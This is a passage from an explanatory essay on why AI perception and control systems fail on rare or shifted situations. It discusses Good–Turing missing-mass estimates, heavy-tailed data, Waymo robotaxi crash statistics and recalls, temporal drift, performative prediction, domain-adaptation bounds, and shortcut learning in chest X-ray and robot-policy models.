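The chance of seeing no example drops to 5% when np is about 3, so a 95% chance of at least one example takes about 3/p runs. The same rule limited the robot-arm experiments, where n trials without a failure were still consistent with a failure rate of 3/n. For the cable, 3/p is 300,000 runs. One robot that cleans once a day would need more than 800 years, and a thousand test robots would need 300 days.

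Customers' robots encounter the cable much sooner. A million robots that each clean once a day come across it about ten times a day. The probability that none of them does on a given day is about 1 in 22,000.

One example is also rarely enough to learn from. A 95% chance of collecting at least ten examples requires about 16/p runs, and a 95% chance of collecting at least a hundred requires about 117/p, or nearly 12 million runs for the cable.

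Treating the runs as independent underestimates how hard it is for the company to record rare situations. Suppose one home in 100,000 has a pet tortoise, which walks around during every run. A run in a randomly chosen home again has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a tortoise. But a group of 1,000 test homes has only a 1% chance of including one with a tortoise, whether the robots run for 300 days or for ten years. To have a 95% chance of seeing a tortoise, the company would need robots in about 300,000 homes.

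### Estimating what is still missing

At odds of 1 in 100,000, no single situation matters much. The engineers would rather know how often robots will meet something of any kind that the data lack. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next situation is of a kind never seen in the data collected so far. With $p_k$ again standing for the share of encounters that belong to kind k, the expected missing mass after n encounters is

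$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n$$

Each kind contributes its share multiplied by the probability that the data still lack it. The engineers can't compute this sum, because they don't know the shares, least of all for kinds they have never seen. But they can estimate it from the kinds they have seen exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $N_1$ kinds occur exactly once among n encounters, the *Good–Turing estimate* is

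$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

This works because an encounter removed at random from the data can stand in for the next one the robot will have. The remaining data lack the removed encounter's kind only if that kind occurred exactly once, which has probability $N_1/n$.

For example, suppose test robots record 20,000 encounters and people sort them into 600 kinds. If 100 of those kinds occur exactly once, the estimate is 100/20,000, or 0.5%. At that rate, about 50 of the next 10,000 encounters would be of kinds missing from the data, the same number as in the first section's invented table.

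The estimate gives the total probability of unseen kinds, not their number, so the 0.5% could consist of 50 kinds or 50,000. The estimate also depends on how finely people divide the data into kinds. If they treat all pet toys as one kind, fewer kinds occur only once and the estimate falls, although the robot has learned nothing. A classifier can't do the sorting alone, because one with 12 classes would assign a foil balloon to one of those 12. The estimate also applies only to homes like the ones in the sample, so an estimate based on employees' homes may be a poor guide to customers' homes.

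### Two tails

More data always reduces the expected missing mass, but the speed depends on how probability is distributed among the rare kinds. For example, if a tail contains 10,000 rare kinds, each with a probability of one in a million per run, together they make up 1% of what robots encounter. After n runs, the expected missing mass is 1% times $e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$. After ten million runs, each kind has occurred about ten times, and on average fewer than one of the 10,000 is still unseen.

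Now imagine that the k-th commonest kind has probability $c/k^2$, where c must be about 0.61 for the probabilities to add up to 1. The commonest kind then makes up 61% of encounters, the tenth 0.6%, and the thousandth less than one in a million. After n runs, most kinds with a probability well above 1/n have occurred, and most of those well below it have not. The boundary lies near $k = \sqrt{cn}$. All the kinds beyond any large k have a total probability of about c/k, so the missing mass is roughly $\sqrt{c/n}$. A more exact calculation gives

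$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] \approx \frac{0.69}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A tenfold cut in the missing mass therefore takes a hundred times as much data.

| Runs | Missing mass, 10,000 equally rare kinds | Missing mass, probabilities falling as 1/k² |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | 0.90% | 0.22% |
| 1 million | 0.37% | 0.069% |
| 10 million | 0.00005% | 0.022% |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 0.0069% |

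After a million runs, the tail of equally rare kinds looks like the bigger problem because it has five times as much missing mass as the other tail. Ten times as much data nearly eliminates its missing mass but reduces the other tail's only to about a third. A single Good–Turing estimate therefore isn't enough to predict what further collection will achieve. An engineer would learn more by computing the estimate on a tenth of the data and again on all of it.

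With heavier tails, the missing mass falls much more slowly. If the probabilities fall as $1/k^a$ with a greater than 1, the missing mass falls as $n^{-(1-1/a)}$, a power law like the ones for robot arms. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 32 times the data if a is 3, 1,000 times if a is 1.5, and a million times if a is 1.2.

All of this assumes that the world does not change. If shops keep introducing new kinds of toy, these add to the missing mass, so even the slow decline in the table is too optimistic.

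### A billion test miles

Engineers of self-driving cars have argued about the shape of the tail for years, because rare situations on the road can kill people. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compared two imaginary cases in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), slides for a NASA workshop. In both, a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average, and the developer drives a billion test miles and fixes whatever goes wrong.

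Suppose a vehicle meets a surprise once per 1 million miles on average, all kinds of surprise are equally common, and the test covers 1 billion miles. If there are 100 kinds, each occurs once per 100 million miles. The test includes each of them about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once per 100 billion miles. The test includes only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

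The developer would record about 1,000 surprises in either case, so distinguishing the two requires looking at how often each kind recurs. The Good–Turing method uses the fraction of surprises whose kind occurred only once to estimate how many future surprises will be of new kinds. With 100 kinds, almost every kind would have occurred several times. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of a kind that occurred only once, giving an estimate that 99% of future surprises will be of kinds the developer hasn't yet recorded.

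In the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. The heavy tail was a hypothesis, and the label on the slide that shows the real world as a heavy-tailed distribution ends in a question mark.

Koopman has since become more confident. Koopman's 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares training data to a million lottery tickets, which probably wouldn't include the grand prize that people care about most. The essay argues that developers have spent tens of billions of dollars finding out that there are too many unusual situations to catch them all, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign means something different from a road worker holding one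 up. Koopman thinks catching enough of these cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

The essay supports this with news about robotaxis rather than data on how often similar situations recur. It also defines an edge case so broadly that any mistake a car makes without an equipment fault qualifies, so mistakes can only count in favour of the theory. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is easier to test, because crash records provide direct evidence.

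### When the rare event is in the data

Koopman adds that training on a known edge case sometimes fails to fix it. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng give a mathematical reason why this could happen. They argue that rare events supply most of the useful training signal for safety, and that noise from common data obscures this signal.

During training, each example pulls every weight in a network slightly up or down, and the software moves each weight in the direction of its average pull, called the gradient. Suppose one example in 1,000 is safety-critical, such as a near miss, and pulls a certain weight up by one unit. Each ordinary example pulls that weight up or down by one unit at random, so the ordinary pulls cancel out on average.

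In a batch of 1,000 examples, the critical one contributes +1, while the ordinary ones add up to a random total that is typically around 32 in either direction, so the weight moves almost at random. In a batch of a million, the critical examples contribute +1,000 and the random total is also around 1,000, so the signal only begins to show. If the engineers could count the ordinary pulls as zero, the signal would show with the first critical example, after about 1,000 examples. The noise from ordinary data therefore makes the network need a thousand times as many examples.

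Liu and Feng prove a general version. Let ρ be the share of critical examples, $\hat\mu_{\text{all}}$ the average of all the pulls, and $\hat\mu_{\text{rare}}$ the same average with every ordinary pull set to zero. Both have the same expected value, but

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{all}}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{rare}})$$

If one example in a million is critical, the ordinary data make the variance at least a million times larger.

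The proof assumes that ordinary pulls cancel out on average and that the squared size of a pull is independent of whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng argue that this independence is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's weights are random. But ordinary pulls don't cancel out then, because the network hasn't yet learned from ordinary examples. Later they roughly cancel out, but a classifier's pulls also shrink on images it already gets right, so there is less noise to obscure the signal. For a perception model, the factor of 1/ρ is therefore probably closer to a worst case than to a typical one. It fits reinforcement learning better, where individual pulls can stay large even when they average to zero.

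Removing the influence of ordinary examples on training doesn't make critical ones easier to find. The engineers still have to collect a million examples to get one critical one, and then recognise it. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone are not enough, because a network also needs to learn from near misses that a car handled well. Part of a crash recording may also contain nothing useful if the danger arose only in the last seconds.

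People usually learn to drive in under 100 hours, as Liu and Feng point out, so they are an exception to the curse of rarity. A new driver has never practised for most emergencies and relies on a general understanding of how things move and people behave. The curse applies to learning about rare events from examples of those events. A learner can avoid it by using features or knowledge that carry over from common situations.

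Other parts of the 2022 paper are now out of date. Liu and Feng wrote that driverless cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers, and that no car that could drive itself within a limited area without human supervision was commercially available.

### Fewer crashes per mile

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's finding that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

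Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result when they compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people typically report to the police. The comparison covered 50 million miles for Waymo and 222 billion for human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% lower. The advantage varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

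These results rule out one strong version of the long-tail argument, that a car can't be safer than a human driver until its developer has dealt with nearly every rare situation. A car that never gets drunk, drowsy or distracted avoids many ordinary crashes. In the first section's sum, lower error rates on common kinds of situation can outweigh higher error rates on rare kinds.

Because of the same averaging, the record provides little evidence about the tail. Liu and Feng put the human rate at about one fatal event per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only two or three in 270 million miles, and a driver no safer than a human would have about a 7% chance of driving that far without one. The evidence that Waymo's cars prevent injuries is therefore much stronger than any evidence the mileage alone could provide that they prevent deaths.

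### Closed lanes, flood water and school buses

Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that few human drivers would make. The company described several of them to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when it recalled its software. Some of these cars failed to perceive something, while others perceived it but made a bad decision.

| Date | What the cars did | Type of failure |
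|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then set off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out | Probably decision |
| April 11 and 19, 2026 | Drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Perception |
| April 20, 2026 | Detected flood water that might be too deep, then drove on slowly | Decision |
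| May 18, 2026 | Drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco, seven cars in all | Perception, decision or both |

The flood is the clearest case. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected the water and drove on. More photographs of floods would not have corrected this, because the car needed to be trained or programmed to stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This reduces how often the cars encounter flooded roads, but not how often they respond wrongly when they do.

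The school-bus failure looks similar. Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says the cars were already stopped or stopping, so they had evidently detected the bus, but they may have misread its lights. In the 2026 essay, Koopman cites a WIRED report that a school district later tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May incidents to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Its software update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. All of the driverless cars had the update by June 29.

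KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the problem recurred in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and another appeared to try to get around a California Highway Patrol car holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. The company then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

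Waymo then issued two more recalls, which Sinkewicz (2026) reported on November 21 in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. At the end of November, one of the two problems still had no fix.

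Construction closures were a known problem that came back after Waymo had updated every car, so these incidents don't fit the second of Koopman's imaginary cases, in which almost every surprise is new. One explanation is that "construction closure" covers many kinds of situation, with different signs, cones, vehicles and road layouts, and that the update dealt with only some of them. Another is that the update never worked reliably, which would be consistent with Koopman's worry about retraining. The recall reports don't describe the training data, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. They also don't say how many closures the cars handled correctly. If that number is large, the error rate may have dropped a great deal between May and November without reaching zero.

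The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. The 3/p rule depends on runs being independent, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they reach the same closed lane. Human drivers who misjudge a closure do so for different reasons.

### New roads

A robotaxi company also changes its deployment distribution whenever it expands. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had expanded to freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Freeways have their own rare situations, and even many miles of driving on city streets include few examples of them.

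A small share of new driving can dominate the missing mass. Suppose a company's data leave a missing mass of 0.01% on city streets and 1% on freeways, where it has driven much less. If 5% of its driving moves to freeways, the overall missing mass is

$$0.95 \times 0.01\% + 0.05 \times 1\% \approx 0.06\%$$

The expansion makes unfamiliar situations six times as common, although the company has lost no data and its cars drive as well as before on city streets. A vacuum maker has the same problem when it starts selling in a country where people sit and sleep on the floor.

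In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) measured how unfamiliar roads affect the prediction of where road users will go next, a step between perception and decision in driving. They took about 45,000 recorded scenarios from a public Waymo dataset, held out the 15% that were most extreme in some respect, rather than a random sample, and trained on the rest. In one test they held out the scenarios with the most irrelevant road users, then deleted those road users, which shouldn't change the right prediction. In two other tests they held out the scenarios with the most potential for danger and those with distinctive road layouts.

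They trained four prediction models and a simple one that used only the car's own past movement. The table shows how much worse each did on the held-out scenarios than on scenarios like those in training. The position error is the distance between the actual final position and the nearest of six predictions. A predicted collision is a predicted path that comes within 25 cm of another road user's actual path.

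| Held-out scenarios | Position error, four models | Position error, simple model | Predicted collisions, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −1% to +1% | +1% | −7% to +4% |
| Most irrelevant road users | +21% to +27% | +12% | −39% to +12% |
| Most potential for danger | +8% to +21% | +3% | +21% to +45% |
| Distinctive road layouts | +8% to +37% | −5% | −9% to 0% |

With a random split, the models would have appeared to have no trouble with new scenarios. The road-layout results are especially relevant to freeways because the held-out roads were mostly long and straight, with few crossings. The simple model's error fell on these roads, so they were not inherently harder. The four full models still did worse there, apparently because they had learned to rely on the busier road layouts in their training data.

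The study has limits as evidence about the tail. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also gave the models the recorded positions of all road users, so the tests exclude perception errors. Removing 15% of scenarios entirely from training is also harsher than the conditions for a large fleet, whose data would contain at least a few examples of most of those scenarios.

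## When the world changes or added data misleads the model

A robotaxi company decides when to expand to new roads and can collect data there first. A vacuum maker has less control, because customers' homes keep changing after the robot is sold. Some errors would remain even if nothing changed, because the correct answer for the same image can differ between homes and added data can lead a model to learn a pattern that fails elsewhere.

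### New things on an old robot's floor

Suppose owners replace 10% of the objects on their floors each year, and one replacement in twenty is a kind of object that didn't exist when the maker took its photographs. After a year, these new kinds of object make up 0.5% of the robot's encounters, the same share as the never-photographed objects in the first section's invented table. If the robot again gets 80% of them wrong, each year of use adds about 40 mistakes per 10,000 encounters. A larger dataset from the original year could prevent these mistakes only if the model learned features from it that also work for the new objects.

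Wear and new markets are easier to prepare for than future products, which a maker can't photograph before someone designs them. The maker can photograph floors through dirty and scratched lenses before it sells any robots, and it can send photographers to a new market before launch.

Methods that help models cope with change over time mostly address gradual changes in familiar classes. *T-QPM* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs as data change, points out that such methods cannot directly identify classes the model has not seen before. A robot vacuum using one might adapt to new styles of socks but still label a new gadget as a sock.

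### How quickly models go out of date

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured how models age on six tasks by training them on older data and testing them on newer data. The table gives its results for ordinary training, as percentages of correct answers except in the row on deaths in hospital. That row gives the AUC, the percentage chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing would score 50.

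| Task | Test data from the training period | Later test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in US yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news article, from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a scientific preprint, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

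Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, though the drops in the rows above average about 15% of the original score. They chose datasets on which performance fell substantially, so we can't infer from their average how much a typical model loses. They tested 13 training methods, including several designed for shifting data, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training. Performance didn't always decline steadily. On the yearbook portraits, models trained on photographs from before 1970 did better on photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

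Later data can also be harder for any model, even one trained on recent data. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) therefore compares old models with models trained on the later period. One old model's accuracy on the yearbook portraits dropped from about 99% to 77% around 1970. That was still about 90% of a newly trained model's accuracy, which implies that the new model got about 86% right. By that estimate, roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from portraits that had become harder to classify, and new training data would have recovered only the other nine.

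Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested whether a long history of data protects a model from later changes. They trained networks on all yearbook portraits up to a given year, tested them on later years, and repeated this with later and later cut-offs. The best convolutional networks averaged about 93% accuracy on the latest year in their training data but 79% on future years. Networks with frozen, pretrained image features lost less, between 7.9 and 10.4 points, but were less accurate to begin with. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this difference to the most accurate networks' reliance on fine details specific to an era. The pretrained networks may also have had an unfair advantage, because their pretraining images were collected after most of the portraits were taken and could have included later fashions.

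These portraits span a century, but a robot vacuum may last only a few years. A shoe from five years ago still looks like a shoe, so gradual changes in style are probably a smaller problem for vacuums than entirely new kinds of object.

### Owners who tidy less

Deploying a robot may change what it encounters. For example, owners who trust a robot vacuum to avoid clutter may stop picking things up before it runs. This is a hypothesis, but it is plausible because not having to tidy first is part of why they bought the vacuum.

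Suppose an old robot mishandles 10% of the objects it meets, so its owner leaves only two on the floor for each run, and it makes an average of one mistake every five runs. A new robot mishandles only 4%, but the owner now leaves out five objects, so the average stays the same. The mix of objects could change too. If the owner used to pick up cables and small toys because they jammed the old robot, but now leaves them out, the new robot will encounter them much more often than they appear in the old robot's recordings.

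Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict, which they call *performative*. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. The model's expected loss in use, its *performative risk*, is

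$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on example z. Ordinary training treats the distribution as fixed and looks for the θ with the lowest loss on it. Here a change in θ also changes the distribution.

The usual response is to retrain on the new data, but then owners may change their habits again. Suppose a maker tunes its model for rooms with θ objects on the floor, and owners respond by leaving 4 + 0.5θ there. A model tuned for 4 objects leads owners to leave 6, a model retrained for 6 leads them to leave 7, and the number continues through 7.5 towards 8. At 8, retraining changes nothing, a condition that Perdomo and colleagues call *performative stability*. If owners responded more strongly, with 4 + 1.2θ, the number would keep growing until they had no more objects to leave on the floor.

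Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss isn't, so the proof doesn't guarantee convergence for a vacuum maker. A stable model may not have the lowest possible performative risk, although under similar conditions stable models are close to the best ones. The theory also assumes that using the same model always produces the same distribution, which leaves out changes with other causes, such as new products.

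No matter how many images a company collects before launch, they can't show habits that owners adopt afterwards. Trials that last months rather than weeks might capture some of these habits, if the testers don't tidy up because they're being recorded.

### When two homes need different answers

A scrap of paper on the floor is litter in one home and a child's drawing in another. If the two look the same, a robot that relies on the image alone will treat them the same and make a mistake in one of the homes. This is concept shift, which the theorem of Ge and colleagues in the first section assumes does not occur.

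Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that allows for it. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of a model h on the training distribution and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate in deployment. For a task with two possible labels, and leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

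The *divergence* d(S, T) compares the inputs. Take any two models in the class under consideration and measure how often they disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of models produces. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single model in the class can reach on both distributions:

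$$\lambda = \min_{h'}\left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves this minimum. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d(S, T) higher in deployment than in training. In training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

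More varied training images can reduce the divergence. A maker can estimate a closely related quantity without labels by training a classifier to distinguish its own images from customers'. The worse that classifier does, the smaller the divergence. But λ depends on the correct labels for both sets of images, so the maker can't estimate it from unlabelled images.

Suppose images from the training homes and a new home have the same distribution, so the divergence is zero, and 4% of them show scraps of paper. The scraps are labeled as litter in the training homes but as drawings in the new home, and all other labels are the same. A model that makes no mistakes in the training homes still gets 4% of images wrong in the new one. For any model that uses only the image, the error rates in the training homes and the new home add up to at least 4%, so λ is 4% and the bound equals the error that occurs.

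Collecting data from more homes doesn't resolve the conflict. If paper is litter in 70% of homes, the best single answer is wrong in the other 30%. More images would only make the 70% estimate more precise.

Extra context can resolve cases where the same picture calls for different answers. The robot might take into account crayons beside the paper, or whether the owner has chosen a "leave paper alone" setting. The same picture with two different settings is then two different inputs, and one model can answer both correctly. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero when both domains follow the same labelling rule and the model class contains it. Asking the owner once could therefore give the robot information that it could not get from any number of photographs.

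Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small in practice. Their example is a spam filter, which works for a new user as long as people generally agree on what spam is. People also agree on how to label most objects on a floor. A charging cable, for example, is an obstacle in every home. A robot maker could probably list the exceptions and ask users about only those.

A large divergence doesn't prove that a model will fail, because the bound is only an upper limit. Forcing the divergence down can also make the model less accurate. Many methods adapt a model by making its features look alike in both domains, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a lower limit on λ for all of them. For example, suppose pet waste makes up 2% of objects in the training homes and 20% in a new home. If the features have the same distribution in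 both, a classifier that uses them must label the same share of objects as waste in both, so its error rates in the two settings add up to at least 18%.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Adding data can itself create a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. The most thorough evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images from one hospital dataset, then on the same images plus those from a second. They did this for 108 combinations of four datasets and nine diagnostic labels. They tested each network on images from both hospitals, so the added images made the training data more like the test data.

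They split the test images into four groups, patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded accuracy on the group where the model did worst. Adding data from the second hospital lowered that accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations, or 43%.

The cause was probably that diseases were more common at some hospitals than at others. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. Knowing the hospital does not help predict who has pneumonia within either dataset, but it does once the two are combined. The hospital is also easy to recognise. A network could separate two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of the image.

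In 37 of the 47 bad cases, accuracy rose for the groups in which this clue gives the right answer and fell for the groups in which it gives the wrong one. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, although other effects may have contributed. For example, adding a hospital where few patients have the disease also lowers its overall share in the data, which can make a network less likely to predict it at any hospital.

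Average accuracy can hide this damage. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that combining data from two sources raised average accuracy. This is compatible with Compton and colleagues' finding, because a shortcut can help most patients while harming the few for whom it is wrong.

Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, found a similar shortcut within one hospital that used two scanners. A radiology resident had told them the scanner was the main source of diversity in X-rays. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung, which appeared in 270 of about 43,000 training images from a Philips scanner but only 36 of about 43,000 from the other scanner. The table gives the AUC in percent.

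| Test images | Trained on Philips images only | Trained on both scanners |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2 | 79.6 |
| Philips scanner | 60.7 | 63.6 |
| Second scanner | 66.6 | 52.5 |

Adding the second scanner seems to have raised the overall score a great deal, yet the score barely rose on one scanner's images and fell on the other's. Of the 77 test images with a collapsed lung, 74 came from the Philips scanner, so a program that recognised the scanner and ignored the lungs would score about 73. If the networks trained on both scanners ranked every Philips image above every image from the other scanner, and otherwise did only as well as the lower two rows indicate, their overall score would be about 80. That is almost exactly what Sourget and colleagues measured, so recognising the scanner could account for nearly all of the apparent gain. The fall on the second scanner is much weaker evidence,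 because it depends on just three images with a collapsed lung.

### Robots that go by the camera angle

Robot researchers often combine demonstrations from many laboratories, each with its own cameras and tasks. The best-known collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains more than a million demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on it. When instructed in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a cola can instead. The training data included both tasks, but they came from different laboratories' collections.

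Xing and colleagues calculated how strongly such pooling ties the camera's viewpoint to the task. Their measure is 0 if the viewpoint carries no information about the task and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large collections that have no viewpoints or tasks in common, it equals

$$\frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each collection, in bits. One option counts as 0 bits, and four equally common options count as 2. If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints, mixed freely, C is 8 and the measure falls to a third. More variety within the collections weakens the link but can't remove it as long as they have nothing in common.

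More variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulated experiment, the team increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, so the policy could identify the task from the viewpoint. Its success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

The team then tested a remedy on a real robot arm. They trained the policy $\pi_0$, a predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, to handle one object as seen from one camera and another object as seen from a second camera. When they swapped the cameras, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the wrong task. After they added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras, success on the swapped pairings rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared, although none of the new demonstrations contained a swapped pairing. Generating artificial images from the missing viewpoints helped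 less, with a success rate of 55%.

### All the pet waste on one floor

A vacuum maker could easily create the same problem. Suppose it has 90,000 images of socks, toys and other objects in homes, and adds 10,000 images of pet waste, all taken on the grey vinyl floor of its test room. Similar vinyl appears in 1% of the home images.

A model could ignore the objects and label everything on grey vinyl as waste. It would be right about all 10,000 images of waste and 89,100 of the other images, an accuracy of 99.1%. A test set drawn at random from the same images would give about the same score. But if 1% of customers' floors are grey vinyl, the robot would detect only about 1% of real pet waste and would steer well clear of every sock on those floors. Ten times as many images of waste from the test room would raise the model's accuracy on the maker's data to 99.5%, but would not make the model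 any better in customers' homes.

A network trained on these images wouldn't necessarily learn this rule, because the shape of the waste also predicts the label. But Xing and colleagues cite evidence that networks learn simpler patterns first, and floor colour is a simpler pattern than the shape of the waste.

Photographing socks and toys in the test room would solve only half the problem. The model could no longer label everything on grey vinyl as waste, but "no waste" would still be the right answer on every other floor in the training data. The maker also has to photograph waste on other floors, which is practical with replicas like iRobot's. If every floor has the same proportion of waste, then

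$$P(\text{waste} \mid \text{floor}) = P(\text{waste})$$

and the floor by itself no longer predicts the label.

### How far balanced collection helps

Collecting balanced data, with every object shown in many settings, removes the cause of this kind of error. The data needs to include every pairing of object and setting, but not every combination of conditions.

Compton and colleagues tested a less demanding version, discarding images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This improved results in 45 of the 47 cases in which adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, but the network then outperformed one trained on a single hospital's data in only 33 of them. In 26 of the 61 cases in which the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the result worse, probably because it threw away data.

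With the total number of images held fixed, the share of combinations in which training on balanced data from two hospitals did worse than training on data from one fell from 27% to 16%. A maker that plans a balanced collection from the start should therefore do better than one that has to discard data to balance its dataset afterwards.

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) examined whether balancing still works with many more groups. They restyled photographs of objects, plants and animals to create 4,800 combinations of subject and visual style. Simple balancing remained competitive with more elaborate methods as the number of groups grew. However, the researchers could control the styles exactly, and they point out that the causes of variation in real data are often unknown or impossible to control.

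A maker can balance only the factors that someone has noticed. It might photograph waste on 50 floors but always under the same portable lamp. Adding more floors also wouldn't make clay replicas look more like real waste. To catch such mistakes, the maker needs to test the model on photos of real pet waste, taken in ordinary homes that weren't a source of training data.

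## Looking for rare cases deliberately and simulating them

Customers' robots encounter rare situations every day, long before the maker's own test robots are likely to record them. The hard part is picking these examples out of a million ordinary runs and getting them to someone who can label them. Developers of driverless cars search their fleets' recordings for such cases and also create them in simulators.

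### From a failure to a new model

*How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (2020), a set of notes on the carmaker's methods, describes a loop for collecting images of caution lights. Engineers first label a small set of images, train a detector and write tests for it. As long as any test fails, they send the fleet a *trigger*, a rough detector that picks out more images like the failing ones. People label these images, and the engineers add them to the training set, retrain the network and write more tests. Before release, the network may run in "shadow mode". NVIDIA explains in a blog post about Tesla that a network in this mode makes predictions during a drive without controlling the car.

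For a robot vacuum, the loop might start with a jammed brush. The robot saves the images from the seconds before the jam, and a person finds a balloon ribbon in them and labels it. Software then searches other stored images for similar features and finds a shoelace and a curtain cord, which people label too. After retraining the model, the maker tests it on ribbons that were not in the training data. The maker also repeats all the old tests, because a model that has improved on ribbons may have become worse at cables.

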